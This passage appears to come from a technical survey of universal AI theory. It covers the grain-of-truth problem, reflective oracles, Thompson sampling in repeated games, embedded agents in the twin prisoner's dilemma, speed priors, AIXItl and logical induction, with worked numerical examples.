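In an ε-Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each agent shows heads in the next round with probability close to 1/2. Let γ be the discount factor, and let winning every round be worth 1. Either agent can get 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every round, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium each gets at least 1/2 − ε. The two values sum to 1, so neither agent gets more than 1/2 + ε, and neither could get more than 1/2 + 2ε by changing its policy. Suppose agent 2 wins when the pennies differ, and agent 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + δ in the next round. Agent 2 can then show tails once and toss a coin from then on, which is worth 1/2 + (1 − γ)·δ. So δ is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the probability of heads in the next round is between 0.48 and 0.52.

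Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for reflective agents. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing construction and correct the 2016 claim that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian. An agent doesn't need this knowledge because its mixture already gives weight to Bayesian opponents, along with every other kind in the class. The new theorem's conclusion is also weaker than the 2016 claim that each agent's policy eventually becomes an ε-best response, meaning that its value comes within ε of the best possible. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows only that play resembles an equilibrium, since agents may stay wrong about actions that nobody tries.

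### Where the randomness comes from

A Bayes-optimal agent gains nothing by randomising, so the agents in the theorem randomise only when two actions have exactly the same expected value. Since they do end up randomising in matching pennies, their beliefs must give both actions the same expected value in the later rounds, at least with high probability.

Foster and Young's work left open what could keep agents exactly indifferent. Here, the oracle does this. It also determines how to complete machines that sometimes run forever. Those machines are part of each agent's mixture, so the oracle can influence the mixture's forecasts enough to make two values exactly equal.

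A policy that breaks ties in a fixed way, such as always choosing heads, is still Bayes-optimal. But this policy is usually outside the reflective class, so the other agent's mixture may give it no weight, and the theorem doesn't cover it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which describes an agent that predicts its future rewards without modelling its environment, also calls random tie-breaking essential for using reflective oracles.

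### Why the impossibility results don't apply

The reflective class violates only one of Nachbar's four conditions, purity. It meets the other three because its dominant mixtures make the policies learnable, any computable change to a policy gives another policy in the class, and the class contains the agents' best responses to their beliefs.

Wyeth and colleagues show this by constructing a randomising policy without the deterministic companion that purity requires. All the machines that can consult the oracle can be listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, the policy queries the oracle about whether T_t is more likely to show heads than tails after the current history, and plays the opposite of the answer. If T_t is deterministic, the oracle's answer is certain, so the policy gives T_t's action in that round probability zero. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so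 each takes at least one action that the constructed policy never takes.

Nachbar's evil twin is also harmless against an agent that randomises in this way. When the agent's move comes from a random answer, the twin's query gets an independent random answer, so if heads and tails are equally likely, the twin wins only half the rounds.

Foster and Young's theorem has no such condition on the class, but it shifts each reward by a random draw from a continuous range. Such a draw is computable with probability zero, so the resulting game is almost certainly outside the class that Wyeth and colleagues consider. A reflective oracle can produce the exact forecast of 0.99/2.01 that made agent 2 indifferent in the earlier example. It can't produce the exact indifference forecast for every pair of real-valued rewards, because there are uncountably many pairs and the mixture makes only countably many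 forecasts, one after each history.

Both theorems are therefore true. But the comparison makes the convergence result look fragile, because it no longer applies to a game if the rewards undergo an uncomputable change, however small.

### Agents who do not know the game

Knowing the rewards matters. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules, or even that another agent exists. Agent 1 repeats the sequence a, a, b, where a and b are the two sides of the coin, and agent 2 always shows a.

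| | Average reward | Best response to the other agent | Average reward from that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (a, a, b, repeated) | 2/3 | always a | 1 |
| Agent 2 (always a) | 1/3 | b, b, a, repeated | 1 |

Each agent could do much better by following a very simple rule. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from its current policy will probably bring zero reward forever. Each agent therefore always expects well over the reward for deviating if it continues with its current policy. For instance, if γ = 0.9, agent 2 always expects a value of at least 0.30 once it has learned the pattern. So neither agent ever deviates, and play never approaches an equilibrium.

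The true environment has positive weight in both priors, so the agents have a grain of truth. They also correctly predict the reward their own policies will earn. They fail because they never test the threat. An agent that knew it was playing matching pennies could dismiss the threat immediately, since no move in that game can lead to zero reward forever regardless of the agent's later moves.

### Thompson sampling

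In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way of choosing between uncertain options that avoids this trap. A version for general environments repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior, so that an environment with posterior weight 0.05 has a 5% chance.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining discount weight.
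3. Update the posterior on everything observed and draw again, slowly raising the share of the discount weight that each horizon has to contain.

With γ = 0.9, a horizon of 22 steps contains 90% of the discount weight, and one of 44 steps contains 99%. In the earlier example, the agent gives the untried right lever a 5% chance of being the better one and, if Bayes-optimal, never pulls it. A Thompson sampler pulls it as soon as it draws the hypothesis that the right lever is better, and the chance that it has not done so after 100 draws is about 0.6%. Even if the lever gives no reward, the sampler keeps pulling it until the horizon ends.

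A dogmatic prior can delay a Thompson sampler's exploration but can't prevent it. Suppose agent 1 gives a posterior weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that showing a always wins. It samples this hypothesis once in a thousand draws on average. It then shows a in the round where it would have shown b, and if agent 2 is still showing a, the reward rules out the environment that punishes deviation.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that this works for any countable class that contains the true environment. The expected gap between the best possible value and the value of the sampler's policy shrinks to zero. With probability one, the posterior weights settle down and the true environment keeps a positive weight. Hypotheses that keep substantial weight must come to agree about the data the agent sees. The agent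 also has a real chance of following each of their optimal policies, so any disagreement about the results of those policies would eventually show up in the data. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one the agent has drawn. Then, with high probability,

value of μ's policy in μ ≈ value of μ's policy in ρ ≤ value of ρ's policy in ρ ≈ value of ρ's policy in μ

The inequality holds because ρ's policy is optimal in ρ. The drawn policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment. This argument fails for the Bayes-optimal agent, which may never follow μ's policy and so never learn that it has misjudged that policy's value.

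To apply this to games, Wyeth and colleagues let every agent draw from the reflective class of environments. Because a machine with the oracle can run the Thompson sampler, the game and the other agents together form an environment in that class. So in any computable game, for every ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is an ε-best response approaches 1. The game doesn't have to repeat a fixed round, and the agents may have different discount factors and draw at different times. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the agents' policies.

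The later paper is also stricter than the earlier one about the weights on hypotheses. Solomonoff's weights 2^(−K) sum to less than one, which Leike and colleagues had called unimportant. The oracle can make up the missing probability for a mixture, but a Thompson sampler must draw a single hypothesis. If the weights sum to 0.9, one draw in ten produces nothing and the agent gets stuck. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require computable weights that sum to one, such as 2^(−n) for the nth machine on a list.

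### Speed, traps and the choice of equilibrium

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think none is likely to exist for classes this large. Mistakes may also recur forever. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the agent suspects that a two-step detour will lead to a higher reward after some unknown step k, but it never does. Trying the detour rules out only the values of k up to that time, so the agent tries it infinitely often. With γ = 0.9, its value in the middle of each attempt is at least 0.045 below the best then available. The attempts become rarer, which is enough to satisfy the theorem.

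Exploration can also greatly reduce reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes the 0.99 lever earns 1 less in total than someone who knows the best lever, while a Thompson sampler earns about 50 less.

Exploration can do permanent damage because of how other agents respond to it. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against g_∞, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. While both cooperate, the sampler can't distinguish g_∞ from an opponent who always cooperates. If its prior includes both, it will eventually draw the always-cooperating opponent and defect. From then on it gets at most 1 per round instead of 3. Its policy may still be a best response, because defecting is now the best it can do. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues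 warn about such traps, and they prove a stronger result only for environments where mistakes become easy to recover from. In those environments, under mild conditions on the discounting, the sampler's average reward per step catches up with that of the best policy.

The agents may also respond badly after histories that never occur. Agents who have each other's programs play well after those histories too, but learning agents can't, since they get no data about parts of the game they never visit. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the learning agents reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers in the prisoner's dilemma may settle on permanent defection, depending on their priors and on chance.

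### One oracle for everyone

These convergence results all assume that every agent consults the same reflective oracle. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, a post that proposes a different approach, objects first to this assumption. Many reflective oracles exist, and real agents would have to replace them with computable approximations, which would probably differ too. The post also argues that the oracle "cheats" because it selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, whereas a realistic account would have to explain how the agents come to agree on one.

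Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road each have the other's program and use the oracle to choose the better side. The oracle can consistently send both left, send both right, or send each left with probability 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues show that consistent answers about a self-contained group of machines can always be extended to a complete reflective oracle, so each of these choices is possible. If one driver has an oracle that sends both left and the other has an oracle that sends both right, each is certain that they will choose the same side, but they always choose opposite sides.

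Drivers who learn from experience could recover from this mismatch, because "always keep right" is computable and so belongs to every oracle's reflective class. But a Bayes-optimal opponent's policy usually isn't computable, and a class built on a different oracle may not contain it, so the agents may have no grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues share the doubt, calling the common oracle a critical assumption that they find hard to justify. They still think reflective oracles could be a distant model of how people reason about one another, since people have limited computing power and must stop somewhere when they think about what others think. They suggest that sharing an oracle is more plausible for partly cooperative groups, such as members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can also reasonably use one oracle for itself and its environment,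 and the environment doesn't have to consult the oracle as long as it belongs to the class. These defences are speculative, and none covers two strangers with opposed interests, as in matching pennies.

The objection doesn't invalidate the theorems, but it limits what they explain. Nachbar concluded that agents can learn an equilibrium only if they have partly coordinated their beliefs before play begins, and a shared oracle is coordination of this kind. Kalai and Lehrer's problem of finding a large class that contains its own best responses has been solved, but there is still no explanation for why independent agents would come to hold beliefs over the same class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) requires the class to be natural as well as general, and by that standard it describes the grain-of-truth problem as still open.

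The *Bayes Savage* post suggests two approaches. One is to find a natural family of oracles in which anything a machine can compute with one oracle, it can compute at least approximately with any other. The other, which the post itself proposes, is to drop the oracle and let hypotheses constrain the environment without fully predicting it. The agent then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the reward it loses by not playing the best response. In a single round of matching pennies with no information about the opponent, showing heads or tails for certain risks a regret of 1, while tossing a coin risks only 1/2, so an agent that follows this rule has its own reason to randomise. The post doesn't prove that such agents converge to an equilibrium.

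## The twin prisoner's dilemma: agents that predict their own actions

An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and has proof that the other player is a copy. The two can't communicate, and each cares only about its own reward. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use these rewards for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
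|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent treats its twin's choice as independent of its own and thinks the twin will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so both twins defect and each gets 1.

Now suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Let a be the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that the twin cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1 + 2b, so the agent cooperates if a − b is greater than 1/2. If both players are equally likely to cooperate overall, a − b is the correlation between their choices. For an exact copy, the correlation is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the twin makes the same choice with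 probability 0.7 whichever option the agent picks, the correlation is 0.4 and the agent defects, since cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 1.6. If that probability is 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so it recommends defecting here. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action, so it favours cooperating with a copy.

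### Hypotheses about whole universes

AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only in response to percepts, so it can't treat its own choice as evidence about a twin. Meulemans and colleagues instead use hypotheses about universes. A universe is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it includes both the agent and its environment. Their agent predicts its own actions and updates on them as it does on percepts.

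Suppose two universes are equally likely. In one, each twin cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Within each universe the twins choose independently, so neither influences the other. But if the agent cooperates, the weight of the cooperative universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the twin cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. An agent that doesn't update on its own action puts the probability that the twin cooperates at 0.5 whichever action it takes, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

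An agent may also need to predict its own actions because it doesn't fully control them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them.

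### Self-AIXI and the gaps in its proof

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). The agent has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. Instead of searching through long plans, it calculates the expected reward of each action, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest. Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour, the policy mixture learns to predict the improvement, and later choices build on it. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

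One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy belongs to the class of policies in its mixture. Satisfying this assumption is the grain-of-truth problem for a single agent. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one in 2025 using reflective oracles, which let a mixture belong to its own class. Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time.

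The proof also assumes that trying an unusual action wouldn't make the agent's predicted later behaviour much worse than usual. Wyeth objects that this essentially assumes the conclusion. In his example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. If the policy mixture assigns a 0.4 chance to the agent swimming after it jumps in, jumping is worth 0.4 and the agent stays. Once in the water, it would certainly swim, because swimming is the better action. But the agent never jumps, so it never learns that it would swim.

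An agent that planned two steps ahead would jump, because its plan would include the swim. But Meulemans and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps is enough in general. For any such number, they constructed a universal machine and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The agent does converge if it plans further and further ahead as time passes.

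Longer plans have a drawback for the robot, because they rely on the assumption that it will control its later actions. Wyeth tried to avoid this with a theorem about self-trust, an agent's belief that it will probably keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked the proof as broken, because it mishandles the values of actions that the agent doesn't take.

### Running Solomonoff induction on one's own actions

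Self-AIXI uses separate mixtures for its policy and its environment, and so treats the two as unrelated. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a simpler design called joint AIXI, which runs Solomonoff induction on the combined sequence of actions and percepts. When announcing the paper, Wyeth wrote that he had found no solid formal proof of the common claim that AIXI can't work as part of its environment.

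Joint AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable, so the universe that contains it may be missing from its hypotheses. Even if the percepts follow a computable rule given the actions, the agent may fail to learn the rule. Solomonoff's unnormalised prior can fail in the same way when arbitrary bits at odd positions are each followed by a copy. Here the actions are the arbitrary bits and the percepts are the copies. On some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictions of the percepts don't converge to the truth, though normalising the prior restores a weak form of convergence. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of these action sequences, so it may still learn the rule, but this isn't guaranteed.

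With a reflective oracle, the mixture can include the agent, and the usual convergence theorems apply. Wyeth also notes that the choice between joint and separate mixtures then makes surprisingly little difference. Each assigns every history at least a fixed, though possibly small, fraction of the probability that the other assigns it, so both learn to predict what happens. But the two mixtures may still disagree strongly about the results of an action the agent almost never takes, and the agent's choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma can depend on those predictions.

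### A predictor that contains agents who use it

Meulemans and colleagues say that a mixture over universes has a grain of truth if it dominates the actual universe. This differs from the usual condition because the actual universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the mixture. Changing the prior may therefore change the universe the agent has to predict. They also require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every finite history positive probability. Otherwise the agent couldn't calculate what to expect after an action it had given zero probability.

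Meulemans and colleagues meet both conditions with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture ρ over machines that can consult an oracle about ρ. Each query tests whether ρ gives bit b a probability above p of coming next after history h. As with reflective oracles, borderline answers may be random. They proved that a consistent ρ exists, but they don't know whether it is unique.

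The inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's prior than a reflective oracle does, because it leaves out the lost probability that the oracle would divide between 0 and 1. But all agents must share one prior, and each machine must fix a limit on its queries for the next bit before making any. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents plan over longer periods and with smaller errors as time passes. Both constructions also need all agents to share one oracle.

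### How twins can learn to cooperate

Suppose the twins play many rounds but care only about the reward in the current one, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. They don't know they are twins. Each assigns prior probability α to the other following the same deterministic policy as itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

The twins break ties in the same way, so they always act alike. This is certain if the other twin is a copy and a coincidence otherwise, so each match raises the probability a twin assigns to the other being a copy. This probability equals a − b, and each twin cooperates once it exceeds 1/2.

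For example, suppose that policies that always defect against a defector have a tenth of the prior weight, and that in each round, half of the other policies that are still defecting stop doing so.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Share of policies still defecting | Probability of a copy if α = 0.2 | Probability of a copy if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.313 | 0.087 |
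| 2 | 0.325 | 0.435 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.541 | 0.199 |
| Limit | 0.100 | (cooperates from round 4) | 0.345 |

With α = 0.2, the twins defect three times and then cooperate forever, but with α = 0.05 they defect forever, even though they are copies in both cases. The threshold between these outcomes is α = 1/11.

### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues describe both outcomes as subjective embedded equilibria. In these equilibria, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. An agent's beliefs may link the others' actions to its own. The researchers prove that Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all actions.

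If all the agents also share the same mixture, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they agree on how the others' behaviour would vary with their own. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent treats the other policies as fixed when it considers changing its own. Under that assumption, an agent in a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma expects a reward of 3 for defecting from mutual cooperation. If the agents agree that each cooperates exactly when the other does, it expects only 1 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

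Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, so mutual defection remains possible. If the agents' prior beliefs treat their own policy as independent of the others', they behave like ordinary Bayesian agents, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on convergence to Nash equilibrium applies. Even with linked beliefs, an agent that knows the rewards would never cooperate with an opponent that is certain to defect, because cooperating would earn 0 and defecting earns at least 1 whatever the other does.

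### Do short programs favour twins?

Whether the twins cooperate depends on α, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior that favors shorter programs makes α large. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to contain the agent's code only once. If that code takes 1,000 bits, two copies add about 1,000 bits to the program, while two unrelated agents of the same complexity add about 2,000. The universe with copies therefore has about 2^1000 times the prior weight of the universe with unrelated agents.

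They measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents, by

log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

Here w(π) and w(ν) are the separate prior weights of the policy and the environment, and w(π, ν) is the prior weight of the universe that combines them. The measure is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the policy and environment together. It is zero if the two are independent and about 1,000 for the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under Solomonoff's weights, some pairs have arbitrarily large values, no matter which universal machine is used to define program length. A positive value lowers the upper bound on prediction loss by the same number of bits. They caution that the actual loss may not fall, because some strongly linked priors give exactly the same predictions as unlinked ones.

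This is a good argument that Solomonoff's prior doesn't treat agents as independent, but a weaker one for a large α. The factor of 2^1000 compares a copy with one particular stranger. There are about 2^1000 possible strangers with code of that length, so their combined weight can be similar to the copy's. The total weight on copies is then a constant that depends on the universal machine, and the theorem doesn't put it above 1/11 or any other threshold.

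Evidence from play can make up for a small α if the shared behaviour is distinctive. If two agents act alike through a history that only one policy in a million would produce, the odds that one is a copy of the other rise by a factor of a million. Constant defection is much weaker evidence, because very short programs produce it.

### The dispute over evidential choice

A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning regardless of α. The agent's action doesn't affect its twin's choice, and defecting earns one more than cooperating whatever the twin does. On this view, the evidential agent confuses a sign of a good outcome with a way of producing one. By similar reasoning, someone might skip a medical test because people who take it are more often ill, even though skipping it wouldn't make them healthier. Evidential theorists can answer that people who already know their symptoms learn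 nothing more about their health from deciding whether to take the test.

Evidential theorists can also point to the results, since evidential twins get 2 each and causal twins get 1 each. A causal theorist may accept that agents disposed to cooperate with their copies do better, yet deny that cooperating is therefore rational once the game has begun.

Meulemans and colleagues accept causal decision theory for an agent that is separate from the system it models. They argue that it misdescribes an agent inside the universe, whose own deliberation is one of the events to predict. Treating the action as an outside intervention would discard accurate information about the twin. This argument is strong for exact copies, because one can't defect while the other cooperates. It is weaker for agents that are merely similar, because an agent that overestimates the resemblance may cooperate with a defector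 and get nothing.

Under functional decision theory, a third position, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its algorithm. This requires a theory of what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave a different output, which Meulemans and colleagues say nobody has yet defined mathematically. Their agent avoids the problem because it is uncertain which policy it is running.

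But cooperation doesn't require evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent with ordinary hypotheses about its environment, including one that the other player's move copies its own current move. If this hypothesis has enough prior weight, the agent also learns to cooperate. Its belief about why the moves match is false, and a preference for simple universes gives less reason to hold it, but the agent behaves the same way.

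### Beliefs about actions never taken

Once the twins settle on cooperation, neither tests its belief that if it defected, the other would too. The mixture still gives defection a positive probability, so each agent can calculate what to expect after defecting. Wyeth considers it an open question what happens to these predictions as that probability approaches zero.

The problem is worse when the agents must also learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An embedded agent can avoid deviating because it has a dogmatic prior about its environment, but also because it would take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

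Thompson sampling overcomes dogmatic priors for agents with ordinary environment hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues leave its extension to embedded agents for future work. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, exploration could destroy the cooperation it was meant to test. If each twin occasionally defected, independently and at random, it would usually find the other cooperating and get a payoff of 3. It would then learn that its random defections don't predict its twin's action.

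## Predictors with limited time: speed priors, AIXItl and logical induction

The agents that solve the grain-of-truth problem use an oracle that no program can compute, and the universal prior isn't computable either. But a real predictor has to answer before the next symbol arrives. One remedy is to penalise hypotheses for running time as well as length, so that programs too slow to use get little weight.

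### Counting time as well as length

Levin's measure, Kt, adds the two costs. If a program p of length ℓ(p) prints a string x in t steps, its cost is

ℓ(p) + log₂ t

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit of code. Schmidhuber (2002) used this idea to build a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior, which gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He called the alternative the speed prior.

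The speed prior is based on a search that runs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. A program that takes t steps to print x prints it in phase i exactly when ℓ + log₂ t ≤ i, and each such phase adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−ℓ) to the probability of x.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show that a program contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t in total to Schmidhuber's prior, so the prior in effect counts length twice. They propose a variant, here called the Kt prior, to which a program contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t.

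Suppose two programs both print the data so far but then print different next bits. The slow one is 100 bits long and takes 2^n steps to print n symbols, while the fast one is 130 bits long and takes n² steps. The table shows which program each prior gives more weight, and by how much.

| Bits seen | Solomonoff's prior | Kt prior | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | slow, 1 billion to 1 | slow, 1.6 to 1 | slow, 1.7 billion to 1 |
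| 60 | slow, 1 billion to 1 | fast, 300,000 to 1 | slow, 3,600 to 1 |
| 80 | slow, 1 billion to 1 | fast, 180 billion to 1 | fast, 160 to 1 |

After 60 bits, the slow program has taken about 10^18 steps and the fast one 3,600. This difference doesn't affect Solomonoff's prior, but both speed priors eventually give more weight to the fast program. The Kt prior also gives a total probability of at most 1/t to all strings that take more than t steps to compute.

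### What the speed priors can learn

The Kt prior's regret bound follows from its weights. If the fast program is right, the prior gives the first n bits a probability of at least 2^(−130)/n², so its log loss is at most 130 + 2 log₂ n bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the predictor makes at most 149 wrong guesses in the first thousand bits and 169 in the first million. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most 130 in total, however long the sequence. If the slow program is right, its weight gives a bound of 100 + n bits, which is worse than the n bits lost by always assigning probability 1/2 to the next bit.

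Filan and colleagues extend the result to random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Hutter's limit on extra wrong guesses, 2H + 2√(E·H), still applies, but H now grows like log n instead of staying below a constant. The extra errors, as a share of all guesses, still tend to zero.

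The proof replaces dominance with the weaker property that the Kt prior gives each string at least its true probability divided by a polynomial in the string's length. A bound that divided by 2^n would be too weak, because a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 gives every n-bit string probability 2^(−n) and so meets this bound without learning anything.

This argument fails for Schmidhuber's prior when the source is random. The coin flips that a program uses to produce random output count towards its length, so counting length twice squares the probability of the data. For n flips of a fair coin, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 4^(−n), while the true probability is 2^(−n), which allows an extra loss of about n bits. Filan and colleagues suspect that the prior does fail on some random sources, but left the question open.

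| | Schmidhuber's prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses on a sequence computable in polynomial time | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
| Random sources computable in polynomial time | No useful bound proved | Learned |
| Time to approximate the prior on any string | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | At most exponential |

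The Kt prior takes longer to compute than Schmidhuber's because long programs contribute more to it. After k phases of the search, the part of the sum still missing is at most 2^(−k) for Schmidhuber's prior and at most 2/(k+1) for the Kt prior. Getting the bound below 1/1000 takes 10 phases and about 18,000 steps for Schmidhuber's prior, but 2,000 phases and more than 10^600 steps for the Kt prior. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but the Kt prior, which has the better guarantee, is far too slow to compute in practice.

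### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI in which a policy's program can be at most l bits long and can compute for at most t steps per action. A simple design would run every program within these limits and use the best output, but deciding which output is best is difficult because AIXI's own measure of value is not computable.

Hutter's solution, described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, is to make each policy state a value along with its action. This number is the policy's estimate of the reward it will obtain under the universal prior. A policy could get itself chosen by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only policies that provably never do:

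1. Generate every string of a fixed length, and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy never overstates its value.
2. Discard the policies longer than l bits, and cut off any that exceed t steps.
3. Before each action, run all the remaining policies and follow the one that states the highest value.

If one policy has a stated value of 0.5 with a proof and another has a stated value of 0.9 without one, AIXItl follows the first, even if the second would earn 0.9.

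Step 1 happens only once, but step 3 takes about 2^l · t computational steps for every action. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 10^33 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action.

AIXItl is optimal in the sense that no policy within the limits, and with a short enough proof, ever outputs a higher value than the one AIXItl acts on. This doesn't guarantee the highest reward, because some good policies lack a short proof and a policy may earn much more than its provable value. The values also depend on the universal prior, so a dogmatic prior would mislead AIXItl too. Raising the limits can't make its actions converge to AIXI's after every history, because AIXI would then be limit computable, and Leike and Hutter proved that it isn't.

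*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the ideal result as an agent that is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same computing time t. Such an agent may not exist. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares it to a universal measure among those computable within time t, which does not exist. AIXItl avoids this problem by using about 2^l times as much time as the policies it competes with.

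### Pricing the results of unfinished computations

AIXItl ignores every policy without a proof, but people often have reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts that nobody has proved. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar limitation, because its definition assumes the output of every program is already known.

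*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, the reasoner publishes prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents every day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, presents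 logical induction as a partial solution to that problem.

The construction combines a growing list of traders into one. Each has a budget that limits its losses, and later traders get less weight. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. No single trader can exploit the market, because the combined trader could then exploit it too.

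Suitable prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Suppose one trader buys 10 · (0.7 − price) shares and another buys 30 · (0.5 − price), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.55, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so the combined trader makes no net trade. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, much as Kakutani's theorem does for the answers of a reflective oracle.

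A program may return 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no single proof covers all inputs. Running it on input n may take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still converges to $1. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the run to finish, make a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat.

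If no efficient method can distinguish the digits of π from random ones, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the nth digit is a 7" converges to 10%. A logical inductor can't become certain that a program runs forever if no proof exists. But for any computable function f, it learns not to expect the program to halt within f(n) steps.

### Beliefs about its own prices

Sentences can also refer to the market, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Its shares are worth $1 if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, every price would be wrong. When orders must vary continuously with the price, the price converges to 80 cents and gets so close that efficient traders can't tell whether it is below 80 cents.

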